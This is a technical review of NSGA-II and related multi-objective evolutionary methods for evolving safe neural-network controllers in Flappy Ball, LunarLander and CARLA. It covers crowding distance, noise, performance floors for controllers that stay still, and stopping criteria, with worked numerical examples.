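Even a designer who wants only the safest controller may have a reason to use two objectives. In *Adapting to Unseen Environments through Explicit Representation of Context*, an earlier study of Flappy Ball, Tutum and Miikkulainen (2020) say their ultimate goal is a controller with no collisions, but they use two objectives because they think a more diverse population speeds up training and helps evolution find good controllers. They cite Knowles, Watson and Corne (2001), who use the term multi-objectivisation for turning a single-objective problem into a multi-objective one.

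A search with one objective can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better solutions exist elsewhere. With w = 0.8, for instance, B scores 16 and C scores 21, so a search that keeps only the best controller discards C. Suppose a small mutation of C would produce a controller with a penalty of 5 and a shortfall of 30. That controller would score 10 and dominate B, but the search can't reach it if no small mutation of B leads there. With separate objectives, C survives because B doesn't dominate it, so the search can still mutate C and may find the better controller.

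Knowles and colleagues tested this idea with simple search algorithms on an artificial problem and on small versions of the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Splitting the objective reduced the number of local optima and improved the search in some cases. In *Helper-objectives* (2004), Jensen added extra objectives to a genetic algorithm and found significantly better average results on the travelling salesman problem and on job scheduling. These experiments support the general mechanism, but routes and schedules are very different from neural networks that drive cars. Trianni and López-Ibáñez provide closer evidence from robot controllers, where multiple objectives produced more varied behaviours.

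Tutum and colleagues repeat the diversity argument for all three of their simulators. They acknowledge that they could also have used a single objective, but they report no run with one. Their experiments compare three network designs, all evolved with NSGA-II, so the results can't show whether the second objective helped.

### The cost of a population

NSGA-II has to run every controller in its population. In Tutum and Miikkulainen's study, a Flappy Ball episode lasted 500 time steps, so a generation of 1,920 episodes took 960,000 steps. The training curves for individual reinforcement learning agents in He and colleagues' study cover about 15 million steps, which is enough for fewer than 16 generations. The full 2,500 generations would take 2.4 billion steps, enough to train 160 such agents. This comparison is rough because the tasks are different and evolution usually stops earlier. In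 CARLA, the full limit would be about 8,000 hours of simulated driving, and Tutum and colleagues evolved each network design only once there because of the computation required.

A designer who knows the right limit or weight, and can train a controller by reinforcement learning, may get a satisfactory one with far less computation than evolving a Pareto front would take. The comparison is different if the alternative is to evolve controllers with a single reward, because that also requires a population and another search for each new weight. NSGA-II can return many trade-offs from one search, although it spends some of its episodes on controllers that the designer would never use.

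### Whether a single reward is enough

Researchers also disagree about whether one number can express everything an agent should aim for. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a single-number, or scalar, reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk aversion. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues defended explicitly multi-objective approaches in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

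*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Miura that several Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, can together express strictly more than one can. The paper also gives an example with a limit on a second reward, in which every optimal agent has to take its history into account. A car that may make one risky overtaking manoeuvre per trip, for instance, has to remember whether it has already made one. A single Markov reward always has at least one optimal agent that looks only at the current situation, so it can't specify the same set of optimal agents. Adding memory to the description of the situation can remove this obstacle, but it makes the reward more complicated to design.

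In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that the value a user ultimately gets from an agent is a single number. They argue for several objectives because a single one may be impossible, undesirable or infeasible to write down at training time, for example because the user's priorities are still unknown. If a car's operator can't yet say how much extra travel time is worth one fewer hard steering correction, a Pareto front lets the designer postpone that decision until the controllers exist. This argument doesn't apply if the operator already has a reliable answer.

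## How NSGA-II ranks, keeps and varies controllers

In each generation of NSGA-II, a population of N parents produces N offspring, and the best N of all 2N controllers become the next parents. The eight controllers from the first section can illustrate one generation with N = 4, where A, D, F and H are the parents and B, C, E and G are their offspring.

### Choosing which controllers breed

NSGA-II chooses parents by binary tournament. It draws two controllers at random and makes the better one a parent, then repeats this until it has N parents, so a good controller can be chosen several times. The controller on the lower-numbered front wins. If both are on the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins, because its scores are less like those of its neighbours.

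None of the four parents dominates A, D or F, so these three form the first front. D dominates H, so H is on the second front and loses a tournament against any of the others. NSGA-II gives A and D an infinite crowding distance because they have the most extreme scores on the first front, so both beat F. Chance decides a tournament between A and D, so A is as likely to breed as D even though it stands still.

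The tournament Tutum and colleagues used comes from DEAP, a Python library for evolutionary algorithms, and differs slightly from the original NSGA-II tournament. If one controller dominates the other, it wins. Otherwise, the one with the larger crowding distance wins, even if it is on a worse front. For example, neither F nor H dominates the other. H is alone on its front, so its crowding distance is infinite, while F's is 2. H would therefore win DEAP's tournament, but F would win the original one because it is on a better front.

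### Crossover and mutation of the weights

For breeding, a network is just a list of numbers. Simulated binary crossover (SBX) takes the numbers at the same position in two parents' lists, p₁ and p₂, and produces one number for each of two offspring:

c₁ = ½[(1 + β)p₁ + (1 − β)p₂]

c₂ = ½[(1 − β)p₁ + (1 + β)p₂]

The spread β depends on a random number u between 0 and 1:

- β = (2u)^(1/(η+1)) if u is at most ½
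- β = (1/(2(1 − u)))^(1/(η+1)) if u is above ½

The designer sets η, the distribution index. With a large η, β is nearly always close to 1, so the offspring stay close to their parents. Suppose η is 20 and the two parents have weights of 0.4 and 1.0. If u is 0.1, β is 0.93 and the new weights are 0.42 and 0.98. If u is 0.9, β is 1.08 and the new weights are 0.38 and 1.02. The average stays at 0.7 both times. If both parents have the same weight, so do the offspring, so crossover makes smaller changes as the population becomes more alike.

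Polynomial mutation then shifts individual weights. In its simple form, the new weight is p + δ × (upper limit − lower limit), where

- δ = (2u)^(1/(η+1)) − 1 if u is below ½
- δ = 1 − (2(1 − u))^(1/(η+1)) otherwise

With η = 20 and u = 0.1, mutation shifts a weight of 0.4 with limits of −1 and 1 by a fraction δ = −0.074 of its range, to about 0.25. Eight in ten mutations shift the weight by less than 7.4 per cent of its range when η = 20, and by less than 23.5 per cent when η = 5.

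Small steps can leave the search stuck at a local optimum or, when there are several objectives, on a local front. Deb and colleagues tested NSGA-II on a problem with 21⁹ (about 794 billion) local fronts, and it got stuck on one of them. After they lowered the mutation index, which makes large shifts more common, it found solutions on the true front.

SBX also treats each number separately, which makes it less effective when several numbers have to change together. Deb and colleagues tested NSGA-II on a problem with rotated variables, where any progress required coordinated changes. NSGA-II got closer to the true front than two competing algorithms, but Deb and colleagues describe the task as difficult for it. The weights of a neural network interact in a similar way. If one unit starts to respond twice as strongly, every unit that receives its signal may need a different weight.

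### Sorting the merged population into fronts

NSGA-II now merges the four parents with their four offspring. For each controller, the algorithm counts how many others dominate it (its domination count) and lists the controllers it dominates.

| Controller | Domination count | Controllers it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | none |
| B | 0 | F |
| C | 0 | F, H |
| D | 0 | G, H |
| E | 0 | H |
| F | 2 | none |
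| G | 1 | H |
| H | 4 | none |

The five controllers with a count of 0 form the first front. NSGA-II goes through their lists and subtracts 1 from a controller's count each time that controller appears. F appears in two lists and G in one, which brings both counts to 0, so F and G form the second front. H appears in three lists, and its count drops to 1. H is also in G's list, which brings its count to 0 when NSGA-II processes the second front, so H forms the third front.

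With M objectives and a population of N, this procedure takes O(MN²) comparisons, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the work. A simpler method, which searches the remaining controllers from scratch for each new front, can take O(MN³). The faster method needs more memory because it stores the lists. For controllers, either method takes little computation compared with the simulation. Merging 96 parents with 96 offspring gives 18,336 pairs to compare, while scoring one generation in Flappy Ball takes 960,000 simulator steps.

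### Filling the N places

NSGA-II fills the next generation with whole fronts, in order, until one doesn't fit. Here the first front has five controllers for four places, so F, G and H are out, and NSGA-II uses crowding distance to choose four of the other five.

To calculate it, NSGA-II sorts the front by each objective in turn. The controllers at the two ends get an infinite distance. For every other controller i, it adds up the gaps between the two neighbours' scores:

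distance(i) = Σ (score of next neighbour − score of previous neighbour) / (highest score − lowest score)

The sum has one term per objective. Dividing by the range stops an objective with large values from outweighing the others. On this front the penalties range from 0 to 60 and the shortfalls from 5 to 100.

| Controller | Penalty term | Shortfall term | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stands still) | | | infinite |
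| B | (15 − 0)/60 = 0.25 | (100 − 45)/95 = 0.58 | 0.83 |
| C | (30 − 5)/60 = 0.42 | (60 − 20)/95 = 0.42 | 0.84 |
| D | (60 − 15)/60 = 0.75 | (45 − 5)/95 = 0.42 | 1.17 |
| E | | | infinite |

B has the smallest distance, so NSGA-II drops it and keeps A, C, D and E. The controller that stands still survives, but B was the safest of those that move, so the lowest penalty among the moving controllers rises from 5 to 15. If a later mutation recreated B while the other four were still there, NSGA-II would drop it again.

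B's distance is only 0.01 smaller than C's, so which one the program drops depends on how it measures the range. Some programs might use the highest and lowest scores in the whole merged population. H has a penalty of 70, so the penalty range would be 70 instead of 60. B's distance would then be 0.79 and C's 0.78, and the program would drop C instead of B.

A is much harder to displace. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes the same problem in prediction models scored on error and size, where a very small model with large errors tends to stay in the population for many generations, although no user would accept it. Crowding distance makes this worse by protecting solutions at the ends of the front. A performance floor, described in the next section, can remove A.

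Removing several controllers at once can leave a gap among those that remain. With only three places, NSGA-II would remove B and C together, leaving nothing between A's penalty of 0 and D's of 30. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024) describes a version by Kukkonen and Deb that removes one candidate at a time and recalculates the distances after each removal. Once B is removed, C's distance rises to 1.34 while D's stays at 1.17, so D is removed next and A, C and E survive. Both experiments and proofs have favoured this version.

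### Settings in the 2020 study

Tutum and colleagues kept NSGA-II's default settings apart from those below, and report that minor variations made little difference.

| Setting | Flappy Ball | LunarLander | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size N | 96 | 96 | 48 |
| Crossover probability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Maximum generations | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Runs per network design | 6 | 5 | 1 |

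The population sizes are multiples of 24 because the computers ran 24 evaluations in parallel. The crossover probability applies to each pair of parents, so about one pair in ten skips crossover and only mutates.

The smallest of the three network designs has 287 weights, including a constant for each unit. In Flappy Ball, six inputs feed ten hidden units, which feed five outputs, then 20 more hidden units, and then the two actions. The second design replaces the first part of the network with a memory module and has 982 weights. The third uses both parts and has 1,207.

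These searches are large for NSGA-II. Deb and colleagues' original test problems had at most 30 variables, and each run evaluated 25,000 candidates. A full Flappy Ball run would evaluate 240,000 controllers, each over 20 episodes.

The study's pseudocode differs from the procedure above because it fills the next generation through another round of tournaments instead of taking whole fronts. Taken literally, this could eliminate a first-front controller that lost to another from the same front, while keeping a dominated controller that won a different tournament. Tutum and colleagues call their strategy elitist, meaning that the best candidates survive, so the pseudocode may be a simplification. Anyone repeating the experiment should use the original NSGA-II rule.

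### Noisy scores

NSGA-II treats every score as exact, but an unsafe controller can get through its 20 episodes without a collision by luck. If all 96 controllers in Flappy Ball collided in 5 per cent of episodes, about 34 would still record no collisions. If one of these kept its first score, it could stay on the front until another controller with no recorded collisions passed more pipes.

It is unclear whether surviving parents kept lucky results in the study. The pseudocode in the 2020 paper, which covers all three simulators, scores the parents in every generation. In the earlier Flappy Ball paper, Tutum and Miikkulainen score only the new offspring, so a surviving parent would keep its earlier score.

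Scoring survivors again can make a good controller lose its place after an unlucky set of episodes. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) examines a simple algorithm with one objective, one parent and one offspring. Its analysis and experiments suggest that even fairly frequent scoring errors hardly slow this algorithm if it never re-evaluates the parent. However, this result concerns how quickly the search finds a good solution. A designer also needs to know whether the chosen controller is safe, so re-testing before the final choice is still useful.

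Dang, Opris and colleagues (2023) proved results for NSGA-II under an extreme form of noise in *Analysing the Robustness of NSGA-II under Noise*. Each evaluation has a probability p of adding a large bonus to both scores, so any candidate that gets the bonus dominates every candidate that doesn't. Parents and offspring each get a new draw in every generation. The task uses strings of n bits, where one score counts the ones at the start and the other counts the zeros at the end.

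If p is below ½ and the population is large enough, the number of generations NSGA-II needs to find the complete front grows roughly as n². A population of 9(n + 1) is enough when p is at most ¼. If p is slightly above ½ (up to 10/19, about 0.53) and there is no crossover, the time grows exponentially with n, so the search is impractical for long strings.

The change is sudden because selection keeps only 100 candidates. With 100 parents, 100 offspring and p = 0.25, about 50 of the 200 candidates are lucky. They take 50 of the 100 places, and the best accurately scored candidates take the rest. At p = 0.52, about 104 candidates are lucky, which is enough to fill every place, so an accurately scored candidate has almost no chance of being kept, however good it is.

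A simpler algorithm that keeps only non-dominated candidates performs far worse under this noise. A single offspring whose score is inflated by noise can cause it to delete every accurately scored candidate, whereas NSGA-II has room to keep dominated ones. Dang and colleagues also tested random errors with a bell-shaped distribution, and NSGA-II again performed better.

These proofs do not cover rare crashes. A crash that ruins both scores in 5 per cent of evaluations is equivalent to a bonus in the other 95 per cent, and neither proof applies to p = 0.95. A controller crash may also affect only the safety score.

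### Population size

A larger population covers more of the front, but it can slow NSGA-II down. *Provable Speedups From Dynamic Population Sizes in Evolutionary Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) proves that changing the population size during a run can speed up the search.

NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II, is less sensitive to population size. It replaces crowding distance with reference points spread across the range of scores and keeps candidates close to each point. Opris (2025), in *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, compared the two algorithms on OneMinMax, a standard test where the goal is to maximise both the number of zeros and the number of ones in a string of n bits. Every string is on the front, because adding a one always removes a zero. NSGA-III covers the front faster than NSGA-II by a factor proportional to the population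 size divided by n. The proof applies only to populations slightly larger than the front, so the proved advantage is modest.

Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024) offer a smaller fix in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*. They explain that NSGA-II's population tends to gather in the middle of the front, so extra members mostly duplicate existing scores. When candidates tie on both front and crowding distance, their version keeps those with rarer scores instead of choosing at random.

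On a harder test with a gap the search must jump, doubling the population makes the original algorithm need about twice as many evaluations. With the new rule, the proven upper bound on evaluations stays the same over a wide range of population sizes. The rule's extra calculation takes about 15 per cent as long as the sorting.

This repair depends on ties, so it would probably help more in Flappy Ball than in CARLA. Flappy Ball's scores are averages of whole numbers of collisions and pipes over 20 episodes, so two controllers can easily have identical scores. CARLA's scores are sums of distances and steering changes, which will almost never match exactly.

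### Three or more objectives

A designer might want more than two objectives. Making wobbliness a separate objective in CARLA would give three, and MO-Gymnasium's version of LunarLander has four. NSGA-II accepts any number of objectives, but crowding distance becomes unreliable with three or more.

*Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) lists NSGA-III, SMS-EMOA, SPEA2 and modified versions of NSGA-II as algorithms with proven good running times on many objectives. It also proves that adding randomness to NSGA-III's choice of survivors can make the search exponentially faster. *SPEA2+* (2026) adds an improved measure of crowding to SPEA2, also with proven running times.

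*Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca, 2024) proves that the original NSGA-II misses a fixed share of the front for an exponentially long time on the task with ones at the start and zeros at the end, extended to four or more objectives. This holds even with a population several times the size of the front. In the paper's experiments, NSGA-II found part of the front quickly and then struggled to find the rest, although larger populations covered more.

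In *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, Zheng and Doerr (2022) proved the first result of this kind, for OneMinMax with three or more objectives, and identified the cause. With two objectives, sorting a front by one score also sorts it by the other in reverse, so C's neighbours are B and D in both lists. With three or more, a candidate can have different neighbours in each list, and those neighbours may be very different from it overall.

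Their example has five solutions with four scores each, where higher is better:

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 99 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second score | 101 | 99 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Third score | 0 | 0 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
| Fourth score | 200 | 200 | 101 | 99 | 100 |

NSGA-II would drop T first because it has the smallest crowding distance, even though it is the only balanced solution and should be the most valuable for diversity. P and Q are nearly identical, as are R and S, while T is unlike any of them. On each of the four objectives, T's score lies between neighbouring scores of 99 and 101, so each objective contributes only 2/101, for a crowding distance of about 0.08. Every other solution gets at least 0.98 from each objective.

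The proof of exponential time uses a related weakness. If many candidates share the same value on an objective, only the two at the ends of that group can gain crowding distance from that objective. In the three-objective version of OneMinMax with n = 100, the front has 2,601 points, but at most 406 candidates can have a crowding distance above zero. NSGA-II chooses among the rest at random and repeatedly loses points it has already found.

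For controllers, the example with five solutions matters more than the exponential bound. Averaged simulator scores can take many more values than counts of ones and zeros, so fewer candidates will have a distance of zero. But misleading neighbours can occur with any kind of score. Zheng and Doerr point out that favouring rare scores does not solve the problem in their example, since no two of the five solutions have all the same scores.

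Zheng and colleagues fix the problem in this example by measuring a candidate's distance across all objectives at once. For each objective, their version sorts the front from best to worst and finds the closest candidate among those ranked ahead. The balanced solution's crowding distance rises from about 0.08 to 8. With two objectives, the new measure can give the same values as the old one, as it does for B, C and D (0.83, 0.84 and 1.17). The new calculation takes longer than the old one, but at most the same order of time as sorting the fronts. They proved that NSGA-II with this measure solves several standard tests with many objectives in polynomial time.

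SMS-EMOA and MO-CMA-ES use hypervolume instead of crowding distance. For two objectives, this is the area of the graph that the front dominates, and each controller's contribution is the area that only it covers. B's contribution is (15 − 5) × (100 − 60) = 400, C's is 225 and D's is 750. If the two ends of the front are kept as before, C is removed and B survives. Hypervolume is slower to calculate than crowding distance when there are many objectives.

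The objectives also don't have to count equally. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) evolved networks for high performance and low connection cost, and treated performance as more important. Its version of NSGA-II used connection cost only with a set probability, which weakened the pressure to reduce it. The designer has to choose this probability in advance, much as they would choose a weight for a weighted sum.

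### The same network in a different order

The same neural network can be encoded with its weights in many different orders, which causes a problem for crossover that none of these changes to ranking addresses. Suppose one hidden unit detects obstacles on the left and another on the right. Swapping the two units, together with all their connections, reorders the controller's weights but leaves its behaviour unchanged. A layer of ten hidden units, like the one in the 2020 study, has 3,628,800 possible orders.

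Two good parents can therefore have bad offspring. If the left detector is the first unit in one parent and the second unit in the other, an offspring may inherit both left detectors and have nothing that responds to obstacles on the right. SBX reduces this risk when each offspring stays close to one parent in all its weights. However, common implementations randomly choose which offspring gets which of the two new values for each weight, which can mix the parents' units.

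Moshaiov and Zadok (2020) say in *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counterpropagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* that this permutation problem makes genetic algorithms a poor choice for evolving neural networks. They still used NSGA-II successfully to evolve controllers for a small simulated robot, with one score for fast, straight driving away from obstacles and another for reaching targets.

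Each network had nine units that sorted sensor readings into types of situation. Before crossover, the program matched each unit from one parent with the most similar unused unit in the other. For about half of the matched pairs, it applied SBX to the weights leading from the two units to the wheels. It left the other pairs unchanged. The experiments compared two kinds of network, so they do not show how much the matching helped.

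Moshaiov and Zadok suggest that MO-CMA-ES may suit neural networks better, although they did not test it. It creates offspring by mutation alone, which avoids mixing incompatible parents. It also learns from successful mutations which weights should change together, which would help with the interacting weights that SBX handles poorly. However, it needs more memory and computation. For 1,207 weights, the table that describes how they vary together has 729,028 distinct entries, and each controller in the population needs its own table.

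## How performance floors and stopping rules exclude controllers that do nothing

In CARLA, a car parked in the middle of its lane gets an almost perfect safety score. It never steers, and if it is 0.1 metres from the lane centre, its penalty adds up to only 60 over the 600 steps of an episode. Tutum and colleagues let their search end once a car had a penalty of 2,043 or less and also came close enough to its target, so a low penalty alone was not enough.

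Only an equally safe car can dominate the parked one, and it is hard to be that safe while steering around bends. A car that rolls straight ahead and stops before the first bend might dominate it, but would be nearly as useless. The parked car also sits at the safe end of the front, where it gets an infinite crowding distance, so it survives and keeps producing offspring.

In Flappy Ball, a ball that takes no action glides until it hits the ground. A controller can do the equivalent of parking by hovering, flapping just often enough to stay in the air without advancing to the next pipe. Hovering doesn't help in LunarLander, where it burns fuel and results in a poor safety score.

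Tutum and colleagues added a minimum performance criterion in Flappy Ball and CARLA so that agents would not optimise safety "by staying still". Their 2020 paper doesn't specify where the algorithm applies this criterion. The only performance test in their pseudocode is in the stopping rule, which includes a performance threshold for Flappy Ball and CARLA but not for LunarLander. The criterion may therefore be that threshold. If so, it affected when the search could end, but not which controllers survived or bred.

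### Ways to impose a floor

Deb and colleagues build limits into the definition of dominance, a method called constrained domination. For a performance floor, a controller's violation is the amount by which it misses the floor. One controller constrained-dominates another in any of these cases:

1. It meets the floor and the other doesn't.
2. Neither meets the floor, and it has the smaller violation.
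3. Both meet the floor, and it dominates the other in the ordinary sense.

The rest of NSGA-II stays the same. If the floor for the eight example controllers is a shortfall of at most 70, then A, with a shortfall of 100, violates it by 30. The other seven meet the floor, so they all rank ahead of A. B, C, D and E form the first front and fill the four places. Without the floor, A took one of those places and B, the safest controller that moves, dropped out.

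Constrained domination needs no penalty factor because it never weighs a violation against an objective. However, the floor takes absolute priority over safety, so H outranks A despite having the highest safety penalty in the group, 70.

The floor also has to apply in the tournaments that choose parents. If the three rules apply only when the population is sorted, an inactive controller alone on the last front can still win DEAP's tournaments because its crowding distance is infinite.

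Deb and colleagues compared constrained domination with a more elaborate method by Ray, Tai and Seow on four problems. NSGA-II generally came closer to the true Pareto front and covered more of it. On one problem, the other method still had many candidates that violated the constraints after 500 generations.

When there are several limits, constrained domination adds up the violations, so a designer who sets one floor in metres and another in parcels delivered first has to put the violations on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by its floor. Fonseca and Fleming's earlier version compares the violations by dominance instead, so a robot that misses one floor slightly can share a front with a robot that misses the other by a long way. Deb and colleagues argue that this may slow the search, but the earlier version also worked well in their one test of it.

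A simpler way to impose a floor is to reject every controller below it before ranking. In the example, this gives the same survivors as constrained domination. But if none of the 48 random networks in the first CARLA generation drove far enough, rejection would leave no controllers to breed from. *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (Özer and Wolfert, 2026) explains that rejecting all candidates that miss the limit, or penalising them equally, gives the search no information about which ones are closer to it.

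Constrained domination can rank controllers that miss the floor only if they miss it by different amounts. In CARLA, a car that gets 10 metres closer to the target outranks one that gets 5 metres closer. In Flappy Ball, if none of the 96 balls has passed a pipe, they all miss a floor on pipes passed by the same amount. A floor on distance flown would rank them by how far they flew.

A designer can also add an extra penalty to both objectives:

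new score = old score + λ × violation

*Push and Pull Search for Solving Constrained Multi-objective Optimization Problems* (2017) describes this method and treats outright rejection, or the "death penalty", as the case where λ is infinite. With a floor of 70, A's scores become 30λ and 100 + 30λ. At λ = 0.1 they are 3 and 103, so A still has the lowest safety penalty and stays on the front. B dominates A once λ reaches 1/6, but A falls behind all seven other controllers only when λ reaches 7/3. *An Improved Two-Archive Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization* (2021) also notes that the results of penalty methods are sensitive to λ. A designer who chose NSGA-II to avoid setting a weight would still have to set λ.

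Finally, the designer can run the search without a floor and delete inactive controllers from the final set. The designer can then try different floors without repeating the search. But the inactive controllers take up places in the population and breed throughout the search, and a controller like B may already be gone by the time they are deleted.

| Method, with a floor of 70 | Controllers left from the example |
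|---|---|
| No floor | A, C, D, E |
| Constrained domination | B, C, D, E |
| Rejection before ranking | B, C, D, E |
| Extra penalty, λ = 0.1 | A, C, D, E |
| Extra penalty, λ = 1 | B, C, D, E |
| Filtering after the search | C, D, E |

### Controllers that just miss the floor

A strict floor can also remove controllers that could lead to better ones. Suppose a controller has a safety penalty of 2 and a shortfall of 72, so it misses the floor of 70 by 2 points. A small mutation might produce a controller with a penalty of 3 and a shortfall of 69, which would be safer than B and meet the floor. But constrained domination ranks the original behind H, so the original would probably be eliminated before that mutation occurred.

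*Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with the IMAP-IGS Preference-Guided Metaheuristic Framework* (2026) warns that constrained domination and penalties can work poorly when very few candidates meet the limits, because candidates that narrowly miss them carry useful genetic material. Emphasizing the limits too heavily can also reduce diversity and make the population converge too early, according to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025).

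One remedy is to tolerate small violations, as in a method described in *Two-Archive Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization* (2017). With a tolerance of 5, the example's floor would be 75 at first, and the designer could tighten it to 70 later. Other methods adjust the tolerance according to how many candidates meet the limits, or keep a separate archive for exploration. These additions matter most when the floor is demanding, because many controllers will meet a floor that only excludes parked cars as soon as the population learns to drive.

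### Where to set the floor

Constrained domination gives different survivors from the same eight controllers as the floor becomes stricter:

| Highest shortfall allowed | Controllers that meet it | Lowest safety penalty among them | Four survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all eight | 0 | A, C, D, E |
| 70 | B to H | 5 | B, C, D, E |
| 50 | C, D, E, G, H | 15 | C, D, E, G |
| 30 | D, E | 30 | C, D, E, G |
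| 10 | E | 60 | C, D, E, G |

A strict floor forces the search to accept less safe controllers. At a limit of 10, the only acceptable controller is E, which has a safety penalty of 60. Constrained domination ranks controllers below the floor by how far they miss it and ignores their safety. At a limit of 30, G ranks ahead of C because it misses the floor by 10 points and C misses it by 15, even though G's safety penalty is 40 and C's is 15. Until some controller meets the floor, the search selects for task performance alone.

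A floor that is too loose can protect poor controllers, because the safest controller that meets it takes over A's position at the end of the front and A's infinite crowding distance. With a shortfall limit of 70, a controller with a penalty of 1 and a shortfall of 70 would be well protected. In CARLA, a car could drive just far enough to meet the floor and then park in mid-lane, where it adds almost nothing to its penalty. The floor should therefore be a level of performance that the designer would accept.

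A controller can also meet a floor on average performance while standing still in some episodes. One that completes the task in 30 per cent of its episodes and stands still in the rest has an average shortfall of 70, the same as one that does 30 per cent of the task every time. To tell them apart, the designer could require a minimum performance in, say, 18 of 20 episodes, which would still allow for two unusually hard ones.

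Sometimes no controller meets both the performance floor and a safety limit. Özer and Wolfert distinguish hard limits, such as legal or safety requirements, from negotiable ones. In their example, a marine contractor designs a steel support structure. The required safety margin is fixed, but the limits on budget and construction time can be relaxed if the people involved accept the result.

The same approach can settle a conflict between the example controllers. If the safety penalty may be at most 20 and the shortfall at most 30, none of the eight qualifies. D would exceed the safety limit by 10 points, and C would exceed the shortfall limit by 15. These excesses aren't directly comparable because the two scales measure different things. If the safety limit is hard, the designer has to relax the performance floor, and C requires the smallest change.

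### The study's stopping thresholds

Tutum and colleagues ended a search before the 2,500-generation limit if a controller reached the thresholds for its task.

| Task | Safety threshold | Performance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flappy Ball | at most 0.01 collisions | at least 22 pipes |
| LunarLander | total reward of at least 200 | none |
| CARLA | safety penalty of at most 2,043 | at most 55 metres from the target |

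In Flappy Ball, a controller meets the collision threshold only if it has no collisions during evaluation. Each score is an average over 20 episodes, so a single collision gives an average of 1/20 = 0.05, which is too high. The threshold would allow one collision only if each controller ran for at least 100 episodes. Still, 20 episodes without a collision are weak evidence that a controller never collides.

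LunarLander's threshold is less strict about crashes. A craft that scores 230 in 14 episodes and crashes in the fifteenth with a score of −100 averages 208, so it passes. With a second such crash, it would average 186 and fail.

In CARLA, the penalty limit of 2,043 over 600 steps is about 3.4 per step. A car could stay under this limit while averaging 0.5 metres from the lane centre and changing its steering by 0.5 at every step, on a scale from −1 to 1. A parked car is far below the limit, so only the distance threshold can exclude it, and only if it starts more than 55 metres from the target.

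The search should stop only when a single controller meets both the safety and performance thresholds. Suppose the thresholds for the eight example controllers are a safety penalty of 20 and a shortfall of 50. C meets both, so the search should stop. It would not be enough for A to meet the safety threshold and E to meet the performance threshold. If different controllers could meet the two thresholds, a parked car and a reckless one could together end the search.

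A joint threshold guarantees that one controller was good enough on that generation's episodes. It doesn't remove the inactive controllers from the front or show that the search has found a good range of trade-offs. In the example, A would still be on the front when C met the threshold and the search stopped.

The controller that triggers the stop may not be in the final set, because in the study's pseudocode selection runs once more after the stopping test, before the program returns the whole parent population. Suppose the thresholds are a penalty of 10 and a shortfall of 60, so that only B meets both. NSGA-II without a floor would drop B for its low crowding distance and return A, C, D and E, none of which meets the thresholds. A program can avoid this by saving a copy of any controller that triggers the stop.

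### Fixed budgets and convergence tests

Most multi-objective searches stop after a fixed number of generations or evaluations. Kitamura and Tanabe (2026), in *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, point out that this number is hard to choose in advance. Too few may end the search before it finds good solutions, and too many may waste computation. In their constrained tests, Deb and colleagues had a reasonably good spread of solutions after 200 generations, but they ran the search for 500 to see whether the spread would last.

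The alternative is to stop when the front stops improving. Many such tests use hypervolume, the area that the front dominates. The calculation needs a fixed worst point, such as a penalty of 100 and a shortfall of 100 in the example. The hypervolume of B, C, D and E is then 7,425. A adds nothing because its shortfall equals the worst point's 100.

Hypervolume can fall during a search. If the population is B, C, D and E, and a mutation produces A, NSGA-II without a floor replaces B, a useful controller, with A, an inactive one. This lowers the hypervolume from 7,425 to 7,025. Kitamura and Tanabe show that NSGA-II's hypervolume also goes up and down on a standard problem with two objectives. A stopping rule can track the highest hypervolume so far, which never falls, instead of the current value.

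Kitamura and Tanabe compared five rules:

| Rule | When it stops the search |
|---|---|
| Best hypervolume | the highest value so far hasn't risen for a set number of generations |
| OCD | recent quality scores vary very little or show no significant trend |
| MGBM | new populations barely dominate old ones |
| Entropy | the spread of scores across a grid stops changing |
| ε-progress | no new solution reaches an empty part of a grid |

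MGBM computes the share of the old population that the new one dominates, minus the share of the new population that the old one dominates. In the example, the old population is A, D, F and H, and the new population without a floor is A, C, D and E. The new controllers dominate F and H, which are half of the old population, and the old controllers dominate none of the new ones, so the result is 0.5, which indicates substantial progress. MGBM smooths this value over many generations and stops the run when it falls below a threshold.

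Kitamura and Tanabe compared stopping rules on eight test problems, with 31 runs of up to 100,000 evaluations on each. They measured how far each rule's stopping point was from the last improvement in the best hypervolume, and doubled the gap if the rule stopped too early. With NSGA-II and two objectives, MGBM and the entropy rule did best, and OCD came last on every problem because it often stopped while the hypervolume was still rising quickly. But when improvements smaller than 0.1 didn't count, OCD had the best average rank.

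The rules were also very sensitive to their settings. MGBM never stopped the search in preliminary tests with its default threshold of 0.0001, so Kitamura and Tanabe raised it to 0.12. They note that most studies still use a fixed budget and suggest that the existing rules don't yet work well enough for practical use.

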